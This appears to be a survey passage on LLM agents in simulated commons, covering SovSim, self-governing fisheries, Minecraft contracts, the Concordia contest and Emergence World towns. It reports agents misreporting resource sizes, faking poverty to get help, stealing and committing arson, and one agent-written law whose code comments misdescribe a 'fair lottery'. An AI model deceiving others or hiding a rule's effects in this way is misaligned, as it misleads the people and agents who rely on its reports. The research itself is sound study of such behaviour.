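*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies what happens when a powerful agent does not have to win votes. It introduces SovSim, in which four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Agents withdraw money in multiples of $3, the remainder doubles up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents do not talk to one another.

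An agent earns a third of what it withdraws plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool. Withdrawing $3 therefore earns the agent 1 and costs each of the four 0.75. The agent gains 0.25 in that round, but the group loses 2. Borah compared four sets of rules:

- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time and can withdraw up to $30 each.
- A boss has the same $30 limit but moves last and sees what the others took.
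- A king also moves last and can take everything that remains.
- A misreporting king can additionally announce a false pool size before the others choose.

The table gives survival rates for six of the eleven models, with five runs per cell:

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
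| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than in the equal game, 72.7 percent lower with a king and 87.3 percent lower with a misreporting king. The boss result is surprising because a boss has no right to take more than anyone else, but moving last was apparently enough to disrupt cooperation in several models.

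A pool can also survive because the weaker agents put up with exploitation. GPT-5's boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, yet the pool always lasted, so the workers must have taken less.

GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a test on choosing a sustainable withdrawal, but its kings took about 96 percent of what the others had left and destroyed the pool in the first round. This suggests the collapses were not simply mistakes in arithmetic. The word "king" does not explain them either, because when Borah replaced the role names with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in every run and GPT-4o still survived in every run.

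Borah based the game on a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. GPT-4o-mini's kings took more than the people did even though they had eleven rounds left to protect, while the people played only once.

Across the six models, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of the 115 rounds in which they could. With five of the models, the king usually announced less than the true amount, which gives the others a reason to take less and leaves more for the king. The other agents could not check the announcement, remove the king or reverse a withdrawal.

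### Agents that write their own laws

In all of these studies, the experimenters chose each group's institution. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm (2026) let the agents write their own rules. In his simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 tons of fish per round and can save any surplus. An agent whose catch and savings fall short starves and leaves the game permanently.

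After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws, each a short program in Python. A law can limit catches, change the penalty for exceeding a limit, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel members. It then goes through several steps:

1. The program runs the law in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the current game. It rejects laws that crash, create resources from nothing or set catch limits that would force an agent into starvation.
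2. The author of a rejected law sees what went wrong and can revise it twice.
3. The other agents see a one-sentence summary and a preview of what the law would change immediately. They do not see the code.
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round until the group amends or repeals it.

Rehm tested this process in three lakes. The first can sustain a catch of 50 tons per round, above the 35 tons that five agents need. In the second, the sustainable catch falls to 32.5 tons, and all five can survive only if they save the early surplus. In the third, it falls to 28 tons, enough for four agents. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every condition.

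Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. Expelled agents do not count as starving, so a group can succeed by expelling members.

| Lake | Government | Lasted without starvation | Lasted with anyone left | Average members at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample fish | None | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.12 |
| Ample fish | Majority vote | 75.0% | 85.0% | 3.98 |
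| Barely enough | None | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Barely enough | Majority vote | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| Too few fish | None | 0% | 20.0% | 0.45 |
| Too few fish | Majority vote | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |
| Too few fish | Vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
| Too few fish | One agent decides | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 |
| Too few fish | Vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 |

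Laws look promising when fish are ample, but the gain in successful runs could be due to chance. Twelve matched runs succeeded only with laws and three only without them (p = .035 before correction). Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for them raises p to .211. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most, from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

Making laws hardly helped when there were too few fish. Extended reasoning and a treasury stocked with 100 units of resources each raised the success rate from 2.5 percent (one run in forty) to 27.5 percent (eleven in forty). All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, while ten of the eleven with the treasury still had all five members at the end. Across all runs that lasted twelve rounds, groups with extended reasoning ended with about 2.2 members on average, although the lake could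 feed four, and groups with the treasury ended with about 4.3.

Agents had to pass a law to pay out the treasury's contents, and only three models succeeded: Qwen 3.5 Flash in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three runs each. With resources to share, agents also proposed far fewer expulsion laws and many more welfare laws.

Extended reasoning had its effect mostly through voting. Groups passed 62.0 percent of proposals with extended reasoning and 23.6 percent without it. This is a counterexample to the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative, although cooperating here often meant voting to expel someone.

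### Why life-saving laws failed

The agents did think of expelling members when the lake could not feed everyone. But across the three lakes, under ordinary majority voting, they rarely passed laws whose preview named the agents to be removed:

| Kind of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, victim named in preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
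| Expulsion, nobody removed yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Many of these laws would also have expelled more agents than necessary. In the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 expulsion laws that named victims would have removed at least two agents, although removing one would have brought the group's needs down to what the lake could supply. Agents voted for such laws only 18 percent of the time when they would have stayed, and 6 percent of the time when they would have been expelled.

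Agents also opposed laws they had written themselves. Nearly all expulsion laws select members by a general rule instead of by name, so an author may not know whom the law will remove until the preview appears. In the poorest lake without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own law 66.1 percent of the time when the preview named only other members, and 18.9 percent of the time when it included the author.

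Letting one agent decide alone raised the success rate to only 15 percent, so voting was not the only obstacle. That agent enacted every expulsion law but passed slightly fewer laws overall than groups that voted. The timing of expulsions may matter more. All seven runs whose first expulsion came in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six whose first expulsion came in the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, though, and groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

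### Consent and disclosure

Rehm tested the effect of the preview by changing when a real law applied. The law expels any agent that cannot meet its needs once the stock falls to a certain level. When Rehm set that level just above the current stock, the law expelled an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. Agents approved this version 8.3 percent of the time. When he set the level at 10 tons, the law had no immediate effect and the preview was empty. Agents approved that version 54.7 percent of the time.

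The two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm ran a follow-up that varied them separately:

| | Expulsion now | Expulsion in a later crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim not named** | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| **Victim named** | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Timing made the bigger difference. Naming the victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. For a deferred law, naming the voter cut approval from 53.8 to 15.3 percent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56.1 to 50.6 percent.

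Rehm interprets the preference for deferral as an effect of how the ballot presents the choice. But the deferred law is also milder, because it expels somebody only if the stock falls to 10 tons, and a voter may reasonably hope that this never happens. In the full simulations, somebody later lost their place in 24 of 66 cases after a group passed a deferred expulsion law, compared with 28 of 31 when the preview named a victim. The experiment does not show whether voters favored deferral because expulsion was less likely or because they gave too little weight to a distant risk.

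Even with only the summary, two-thirds of the agents voting on a deferred law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so ignorance of it does not fully explain their votes. When Rehm showed agents the full code, 80 percent mentioned it, and approval of the deferred law fell from 74.3 to 35.4 percent. He concludes that showing the code does not close the gap between the two laws, because agents were six times as likely to approve the deferred law as the immediate one with the summary and eight times as likely with the code. In percentage points, however, the gap halved, from 62 to 31. Approval of harmless versions of the law fell by a similar amount, so reading code seems to have made agents more reluctant to approve laws in general.

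Agreeing to a harsh rule before anyone knows whom it will affect can be fairer than voting on a named victim, since nobody can write an exception for themselves. But voters need to know how the rule will choose. In one run, a law that recalculated membership each round passed 5–0 after a preview showed all five agents as active. Two rounds later, it had expelled four of them. In another run, comments in the code described a "fair lottery", but the code selected members by how long they had been in the game. The preview listed the four agents it would expel, and three of those four voted for it. Among the runs with too few fish and ordinary majority voting, this was the only one in which nobody starved.

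The sandbox tests a law only against the current lake, so it misses effects that depend on a future shortage. A welfare law that paid agents without taking the money from the treasury passed the test because no agent was poor enough that day to receive a payment. Since the laws are programs, the sandbox could also run them on a nearly empty lake and show voters the result. This would give voters more information, but the group might then pass fewer of the laws it needs. In Rehm's first experiment, a truthful sentence naming the future victim lowered approval of the deferred law from 54.7 to 32.6 percent.

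A single sentence can also change whether agents consent to their own expulsion. In a separate set of ballots with too few fish, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 percent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Rehm treats the effect of the duty note as an upper limit because the note also praises expulsion when survival requires it and promises that sacrifice will be rewarded. False information had a similarly large effect in a test on Qwen 3.5 Flash. A fake official correction, which claimed among other things that the victim had agreed to leave, raised approval from 3 to 37 out of 40 ballots.

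Rehm also reports that a note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning lowered agents' approval of expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the expelled agent would not survive lowered it by 10. Rehm takes this to mean that agents care more about due process than about a peer's death. But the law on the ballot met none of the requirements in the first note, so agents who voted against it may just have been following the stated rules.

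### Comparing the institutions

The institutions differ in who makes the rule, who enforces it and whether an agent can ignore it:

| Institution | Who makes the rule | Who enforces it | Can an agent ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted norm | All agents | Any agent willing to pay to punish | Yes |
| Restitution | The experimenter | A majority, through the program | No, once the majority votes |
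| Elected leader's agenda | The winning candidate | Nobody | Yes |
| King | The experimenter | Nobody | The king has no limit to obey |
| Majority-made law | The agents | The program | No |
| Law made by one agent | That agent | The program | No |

Rules can help even when they are not binding. Agents could ignore an elected leader's agenda, but a good agenda gave them a common plan, and groups of GPT-4o agents that had usually collapsed within two cycles lasted more than four. Such plans work best when most agents would limit what they take if they knew the others would too. An agent set on taking everything can ignore a plan, so groups with such an agent need something like restitution, which does not depend on the offender's cooperation.

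Binding rules have a different weakness, because a group must first agree on them. Agents passed catch limits fairly often when there was enough for everyone, but they could rarely agree on who should lose out when there was not. In most of the runs that the stocked treasury saved, agents did not have to make that decision, which suggests that it helps to build up reserves while fish are plentiful. Rehm's agents could have built reserves themselves by taxing early catches, but in the poorest lake they almost never set aside enough.

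The effect of concentrating power in one agent depended on what that agent could do. A king in SovSim could take the resource directly, and most groups collapsed. The lone lawmaker in GovSim-SelfGovern could govern only through laws that the sandbox checked, and its groups did no worse than those that voted. However, the sandbox did not allow any law to expel the lawmaker, which would be a flaw under Ostrom's principles.

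None of these experiments tests graduated sanctions on their own. Restitution takes back the whole catch, and expulsion is permanent. The programs also enforce binding rules without error or cost, so the experiments provide little evidence about mistaken punishments, which are one reason to start with a mild penalty. An expulsion law could permanently remove an agent for one memory failure, when a warning might have been enough.

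## Evidence from open-ended simulated worlds

In these fisheries, an agent catches 10 tons of fish just by deciding to, so the program has an exact record of what each agent did. In an open-ended world, an agent that decides to clean a river still has to find the river, work out how to remove the waste and deal with whatever goes wrong. If it has promised to keep the river clean, somebody also has to decide how clean the river must be for the promise to count as kept. If the river stays dirty, the agent may have defected, misunderstood the promise, or tried to clean the river and failed.

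### Contracts between agents without language

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested contracts on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning before anyone tried them on generative agents in such worlds. The journal version is *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024). One of the test worlds, Cleanup, is a grid where agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is fairly free of waste. Removing waste earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to one another and the apples stop growing.

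One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. In Cleanup, the contract sets a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, and the other agents share the cost. With two agents and a payment of 0.1, an agent that removes 50 pieces receives 5 from its partner, the same reward as eating five apples. The program makes the payments automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that nobody can break such a contract, because it leaves agents free to do anything and only changes what each action earns.

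They also prove a stronger result than Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which leaves universal defection possible. If a single agent proposes the contract, everyone can observe the whole state of the world, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. However, the agents can divide that total very unequally. If two agents earn nothing without a contract and 100 between them with one, the second agent gains nothing by refusing, so the proposer can offer it practically nothing and keep the rest. Letting several agents make proposals is not a safe remedy, because the total may then fall short of the maximum.

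Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs of each setup. Contracts worked easily in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training did less well, probably because the agents were choosing between contracts before they had learned to play under them. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then kept their way of playing fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex worlds, this method did at least as well as training one controller to run all the agents, except in a two-agent world with so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way.

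These agents had little to negotiate, though. The researchers had already decided that a Cleanup contract would reward waste removal, and the agents chose only the amount. A generative agent can propose any terms it can put into words, but someone then has to work out what those terms require.

### A contract negotiated in Minecraft

Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, made an early attempt at this in Minecraft, a video game in which players mine and build with blocks. They started from Voyager, an existing agent that plays the game by having a language model write code. They took out the parts that set Voyager's goals and stored its old programs, and added a negotiation stage and a judge. A run goes like this:

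1. Two agents exchange messages until they agree on a contract.
2. Each agent's model writes code that moves its character around the world.
3. The judge assesses whether the agents are keeping to the contract.
4. Each agent revises its code to earn more, using its own assessment and the judge's feedback.

In the first world, Double-Vein, the agents earn points by mining iron and diamonds. One agent has an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds, and the other has a stone pickaxe, which cannot. The ores are also worth different amounts to each of them. In a published transcript, an agent called Gizmo gets 4 emeralds for each of the 12 pieces of iron, and an agent called Glitch gets 5 for each of the 6 diamonds. Both agree at once that Gizmo should mine all the iron and Glitch all the diamonds, which earns them 48 and 30. They then bargain over how many emeralds Gizmo should hand over at the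 end:

| Offer | Transfer to Glitch | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second (accepted) | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch made its first counteroffer because of an arithmetic mistake. It added the 10 emeralds to its own total but forgot to subtract them from Gizmo's, so it thought Gizmo would be ahead by 48 to 40. It asked for 14 and claimed this would make them equal. Gizmo noticed the error and offered 9, which would make their totals equal. Glitch then asked for 11 because diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepted.

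The mistake did not reduce the group's total, which is 78 whatever the transfer. The group gains because each ore goes to the agent that values it more. Suppose iron is worth only 1 emerald to Glitch, and without a contract Glitch mines all the diamonds and half the iron. Gizmo then gets 24 and Glitch 36, for a total of 60, and both do better under the contract. Yocum and colleagues found this pattern in their comparison. Agents without a contract divided the ore as selfish players would and earned less in total, while agents under either of the contracts presented in the paper earned the highest possible total.

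The agents argued about what was fair. The theory of selfish proposers predicts that each would try to push the other down to what it would have earned alone, but neither did, and neither mentioned that figure. They reached a reasonable deal here, but an agent that only checks whether a split looks even could accept 41 emeralds without noticing that it could earn 45 on its own.

The second world is a Minecraft version of Cleanup. Players collect from three giant mushrooms, which regrow only while the river contains fewer than 7 blocks of slime. Under one contract, one agent always cleaned and the other always collected. Under the second, they swapped jobs regularly. Both contracts did better than no contract, but permanent jobs produced more than rotation. Yocum and colleagues observed that switching jobs reduced output, presumably because the agents had to walk between the river and the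 mushrooms and needed working code for both tasks. Rotation shares the unrewarded job without any transfer of reward, whereas permanent jobs require the collector to transfer reward to the cleaner. The more productive arrangement therefore depends more on someone enforcing the transfer.

Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, as does Yocum in an MIT thesis of the same title (2024). Two successful contracts in each world show that generative agents can write a useful agreement and carry it out, but not how reliably they do so. The comparison with no contract also doesn't show how much the judge mattered. Negotiating gives the agents a shared plan, and in GovSim a shared plan helped even though nobody enforced it. A third condition, in which the agents negotiate but nobody judges them, would separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of the judge.

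Later work suggests that success in simple settings may not carry over to complex ones. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan et al., 2024) gave generative agents commitment devices, which let an agent bind itself to a course of action. The agents reached the best outcome for the group in simple games but used the devices less effectively in complex games that changed over time. CoopEval's successful contracts were also for simple games.

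### Judging compliance with contracts in words

The Double-Vein contract leaves room for dispute when something goes wrong. Suppose Glitch has mined only four of the six diamonds when time runs out. The contract does not make payment depend on Glitch finishing, so on a literal reading Gizmo still owes 11 emeralds, and they end with 37 and 31. A judge who thinks the payment was for a full share of the work might reduce it. Or suppose Glitch's code breaks one block of iron on the way to a diamond. This violates the contract, but the agents never agreed on a penalty. A small fine would compensate Gizmo for its loss of 4 emeralds, while cancelling the whole transfer would cost Glitch 11.

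The contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues used require no judge in any of these cases, because they set the reward transfer for every relevant action in advance. When a contract is written in natural language, a judge has to decide what the agents meant, what happened and what the remedy should be.

Even with a complete record, it can be difficult to tell why an agent fell short. A judge can count the ore in an agent's inventory, but an agent that has decided not to mine may look the same as one whose code keeps failing. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) studied Minecraft agents that shared a goal and so had no reason to cheat one another. Their performance still fell by as much as 15 percent when they had to communicate detailed plans. A judge that treats every shortfall as a violation would therefore punish some agents for poor communication or poor coding.

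Agents can reduce the uncertainty by writing terms that the game can measure. "Keep the slime below 7 blocks" is easier to judge than "clean the river regularly", but a fixed limit can penalize a hard-working cleaner if slime spreads faster than anyone expected. Paying for each block removed avoids this, but the cleaner then gets paid even if the river never becomes clean enough for mushrooms to grow. The terms determine which agent bears the risk of bad luck, and if the wording is vague, each agent may assume the other bears it.

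Another option is to judge the code before anyone acts. In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) has language models write complete Python policies for Cleanup and a similar game, then revise them after seeing how copies of each policy perform together. Before signing a contract, an agent could run its partner's policy in a test world, much as Rehm's sandbox tests laws. This would work less well for agents like Yocum and colleagues', which keep rewriting their code during play.

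### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

The Minecraft agents could settle their terms with a single partner before they started. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest for agents that have to cooperate with strangers. Concordia is a simulation that runs entirely in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens, tells the agents what they observe and calculates their scores. The contest used five kinds of situation:

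| Situation | What the agents do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite but wants company |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Pushing too hard can lose the deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Strikers give up pay, but higher wages benefit everyone |
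| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each village must contribute, and its people must accept the deal |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt | It depends on the game |

The strike is closest to a public goods game, because a worker who stays on the job gets paid that day and still benefits if the others win a raise. Pub Coordination has no explicit conflict between the players, so a high average across the five situations would not prove that an agent can handle social dilemmas in Dawes's sense.

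Twenty-five teams entered. Each team wrote the software around the language model, such as memory and planning, but all entries ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, so a richer team could not win by paying for a better model. The organizers tested each entry in groups with their own characters, which included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In resident mode, copies of the entry made up most of the group, which tested whether its way of cooperating held up when a few outsiders joined. In visitor mode, the entry was in the minority and had to adapt to the majority's habits.

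Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, which is not a cooperation rate. Scores varied widely, with an average close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent, and most did about the same or worse.

Before the contest, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best entries from the baseline, while the worst entries were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Games with fixed payoffs and no conversation cannot test persuasion or negotiation.

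The entries seem to have generalized poorly. Teams developed them on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested them on 14 hidden ones. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have tailored their agents to those scenarios. But the hidden scenarios differed in place, time, number of players and partners, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to unfamiliar partners. Testing an agent in a familiar scenario with new partners, and then in a new scenario with familiar partners, would measure the effect of partners more directly.

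The model, Gemma 2 9B, was also a serious limitation. Agents got distracted from their task or acted differently from the strategy in their own code, so an entry whose code instructed it to cooperate could lose points because the model did not follow the instruction. Gemma 2 9B was already small in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents running on late-2026 models could do.

### Five societies that differ in their models

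Concordia's scenarios end after a few rounds or days of play. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) instead ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents who had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, publishing, voting and fighting. The towns had the same roles and rules, but four each used a different model and the fifth mixed all four.

Every agent starts with 3 credits. Its energy falls constantly, it needs credits to recharge, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. An agent can also steal up to 10 credits from another, which helps the thief survive but adds nothing to the group's supply.

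| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes as a share of all actions | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 15 |

Crimes here are mainly punches, thefts and arson. The figure for the mixed town follows from the separate rates for its four models.

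Groups that committed fewer crimes did not always survive longer. Gizmodo counts only two crimes among the GPT-5-mini agents, but all ten died within a week because they did not take the actions needed to survive. The Gemini agents all survived the 15 days, though they committed crimes throughout. The Grok agents were violent and committed 183 crimes, by Gizmodo's count, before the last one died on about the fourth day.

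Agents also had mixed instructions about crime. Their prompts call violence criminal and theft illegal. But agents have a need for influence whose level falls over time, and the same prompts list punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it. The agent in the role of conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict". The arson tool's description reserves it for characters driven to destruction, revenge or chaos, which an agent could read as an invitation to play one. Some differences between models may therefore reflect how readily each one acts out a dramatic role.

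The towns had laws but little enforcement. Akkil and colleagues describe no automatic penalty for a crime. Agents could file a complaint at the police station, and a vote of at least 70 percent could change the constitution, sanction an agent or remove one. That meant seven votes in a town of ten, but all three votes in a town with three survivors, so an offender among them could block its own punishment. According to heise's *Research simulation*, the Grok agents passed laws and then ignored them. Claude's agents approved 98 percent of the proposals they voted on and committed no crimes, so we can't tell from their town whether their laws would have restrained an offender.

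Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They write that the general outcome was the same every time while the numbers varied, and they decline to rank the models. They also chose cheaper models, so the results are weak support for Desmarais's (2026) claim in Euronews about what happens when "advanced AI agents" run societies without oversight. Emergence AI, the company behind the study, is an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026) with a commercial interest in the paper's argument that short tests of single models are not enough, because its platform offers longer tests. It has released the prompts and logs, so others can check the analysis.

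### The Claude agent that turned to theft

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The finding that attracted the most attention was that Claude agents committed crimes there after committing none in their own town, though only one of the two did, a risk researcher named Kade. By the tenth day, a Gemini agent named Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions were threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice.

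Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that agents adopt the norms of those around them. But Kade may not have changed. An agent that cooperates until attacked and then retaliates would commit no crimes in a peaceful town and a few in a violent one. Kade's two thefts fit this pattern, since both were from Flora, which had burned Kade's home. Theft also let Kade retaliate against Flora alone, whereas an agent in GovSim's fishery cannot retaliate only against one that overfishes. Evidence of drift would be crimes by Kade against agents that had not harmed it.

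The Grok agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixed town's law-abiding majority, although elsewhere they describe that majority as violent. "Law-abiding" is closer, since two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the town's crimes. Roles could also explain part of the change. In the all-Grok town, the first fights involved the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. Gemini agents held those jobs in the mixed town, where Grok agents filled only three roles instead of ten. Repeating the run with the models swapped between roles would separate the effect of the neighbours from the effect of the role.

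The crime counts are uncertain. The main analysis gives 237 crimes in the mixed town, while heise reports more than 350. Akkil and colleagues attribute 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Their count for Kade includes a threat, although their definition of crime covers only punches, thefts and arson.

### Lies and unfinished deals

Claude's town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for help, claiming that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's records showed that it still had credits. This is free-riding on other agents' generosity, and it involves no tool that counts as criminal. Akkil and colleagues confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four among the Grok agents and three among the Gemini agents. The ranking means little, because a plea sent to five agents counts as five lies, and the Grok agents had only a few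 days to lie.

Agents also tried to make deals without a contract or a judge. The Grok agents offered about 25 times to trade something for a vote and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades, and in one the agent that had received the credits gave them back. No bribe went through. Sometimes the payment never arrived, and sometimes the other agent voted the opposite way. Some agents may have refused the offer, so these figures do not show how often agents broke a promise.

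The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 logged actions for lies, then checked its accusations against the records. This in effect tests how well a language model would judge agents by their words. The model made 81 accusations of deception. The records supported 50 of them, including 11 from experiments the agents had openly declared, contradicted 14, and could not settle the other 17. Some of the 14 false accusations were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so a contract judge that made the same mistake would punish victims for complaining.

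## How far the simulations match human groups

Nobody ran Emergence World's towns with human inhabitants, so the crimes and lies there are weak evidence of how people would have behaved. Researchers have to put people and agents in the same situation to find that out.

The simplest comparison is between cooperation rates. Gao and Raffo had their models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in two settings. In the first, both partners remembered earlier rounds. In the second, they told the agent that its opponent would keep changing, and the opponent had no memory. Every model's cooperation rate differed from the human rate in both settings. However, the second setting did not quite match the game that people had played, because people who change partners still remember earlier rounds.

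Models can also play well but differently from people. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies. But when the researchers swapped one classical opponent for another mid-game, the models adapted more slowly than people did.

### A dilemma with 600 players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large human experiment from 2012 with LLM agents as the players. Each player plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network is a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other is uneven, with 604 players who have between 2 and 16 neighbours. In the 2012 experiment, people cooperated about equally in both networks, although theorists had expected more cooperation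 in the uneven one.

In each round, a player chooses one action toward all its neighbours. Two cooperators get 7 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, both actions earn 0, so defection is only weakly dominant and the game falls just outside Dawes's definition of a social dilemma.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found very different levels of cooperation. They kept a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation came closest to people's. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and it again reached similar levels in the two networks. The researchers also ran both networks with connections that changed at random every round. The table gives average cooperation rates and, in brackets, the standard deviation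 of individual players' rates in percentage points:

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Overall cooperation is similar partly because the researchers chose the model for that similarity. Individual differences are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice. In three of the four conditions, people differed from one another more than twice as much as the agents did. The exception is the fixed uneven network, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours and agents with 16 face different circumstances throughout the game.

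Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then looked at conditional cooperation, or how a player's choice depends on its own last move and on how many neighbours cooperated. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the number of cooperating neighbours, with separate lines after cooperating and after defecting. The agents' responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. After agents defected on the lattice, their response sloped the opposite way from people's. After they cooperated there, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points.

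Some participants in the original experiment may have played at random, so the researchers replaced some agents with players that flip a coin each round. With 20 percent coin-flippers on the lattice, the short-term rises and falls in cooperation and the spread of individual cooperation rates both matched the human data better. The fit on several measures kept improving well beyond 20 percent. The spread matched best with 50 percent coin-flippers, and behaviour after a cooperative move with 90 percent.

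The fit improves because coin-flippers cooperate half the time. A lattice with 40 percent of them would average about 37.5 percent cooperation if the other agents did not change, close to the human 36.8 percent. People who had just cooperated evidently did so again about half the time, as a coin-flipper would. A closer fit therefore doesn't mean the simulation has captured how people decide. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise warn against treating the random players as a correction that makes the model human-like.

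### How opposite rules can give the same cooperation rate

Suppose that in two large populations, every player sees what share of the others cooperated in the last round. In population A, players follow the crowd, while in population B they do the reverse:

| Share that cooperated last round | Chance of cooperating, A | Chance of cooperating, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
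| 80% | 60% | 20% |

If x is the share of players that cooperated, a player's chance of cooperating is 0.2 + 0.5x in A and 0.6 − 0.5x in B. Both populations settle at 40 percent cooperation, because at x = 0.4 each rule gives 0.4 again. An observer who records only the cooperation rate cannot tell them apart, although players in A and B follow different rules.

Without intervention, cooperation settles at 40 percent in both A and B, but the two populations respond differently to a subsidy that makes a fifth of the players cooperate in every round. If x is the share of players who cooperate, A then settles where x = 0.2 + 0.8(0.2 + 0.5x), which is 60 percent, and B settles where x = 0.2 + 0.8(0.6 − 0.5x), which is about 49 percent. If people behave like A and a simulation behaves like B, the simulation matches the cooperation rate without the subsidy exactly but predicts less than half of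 the subsidy's effect.

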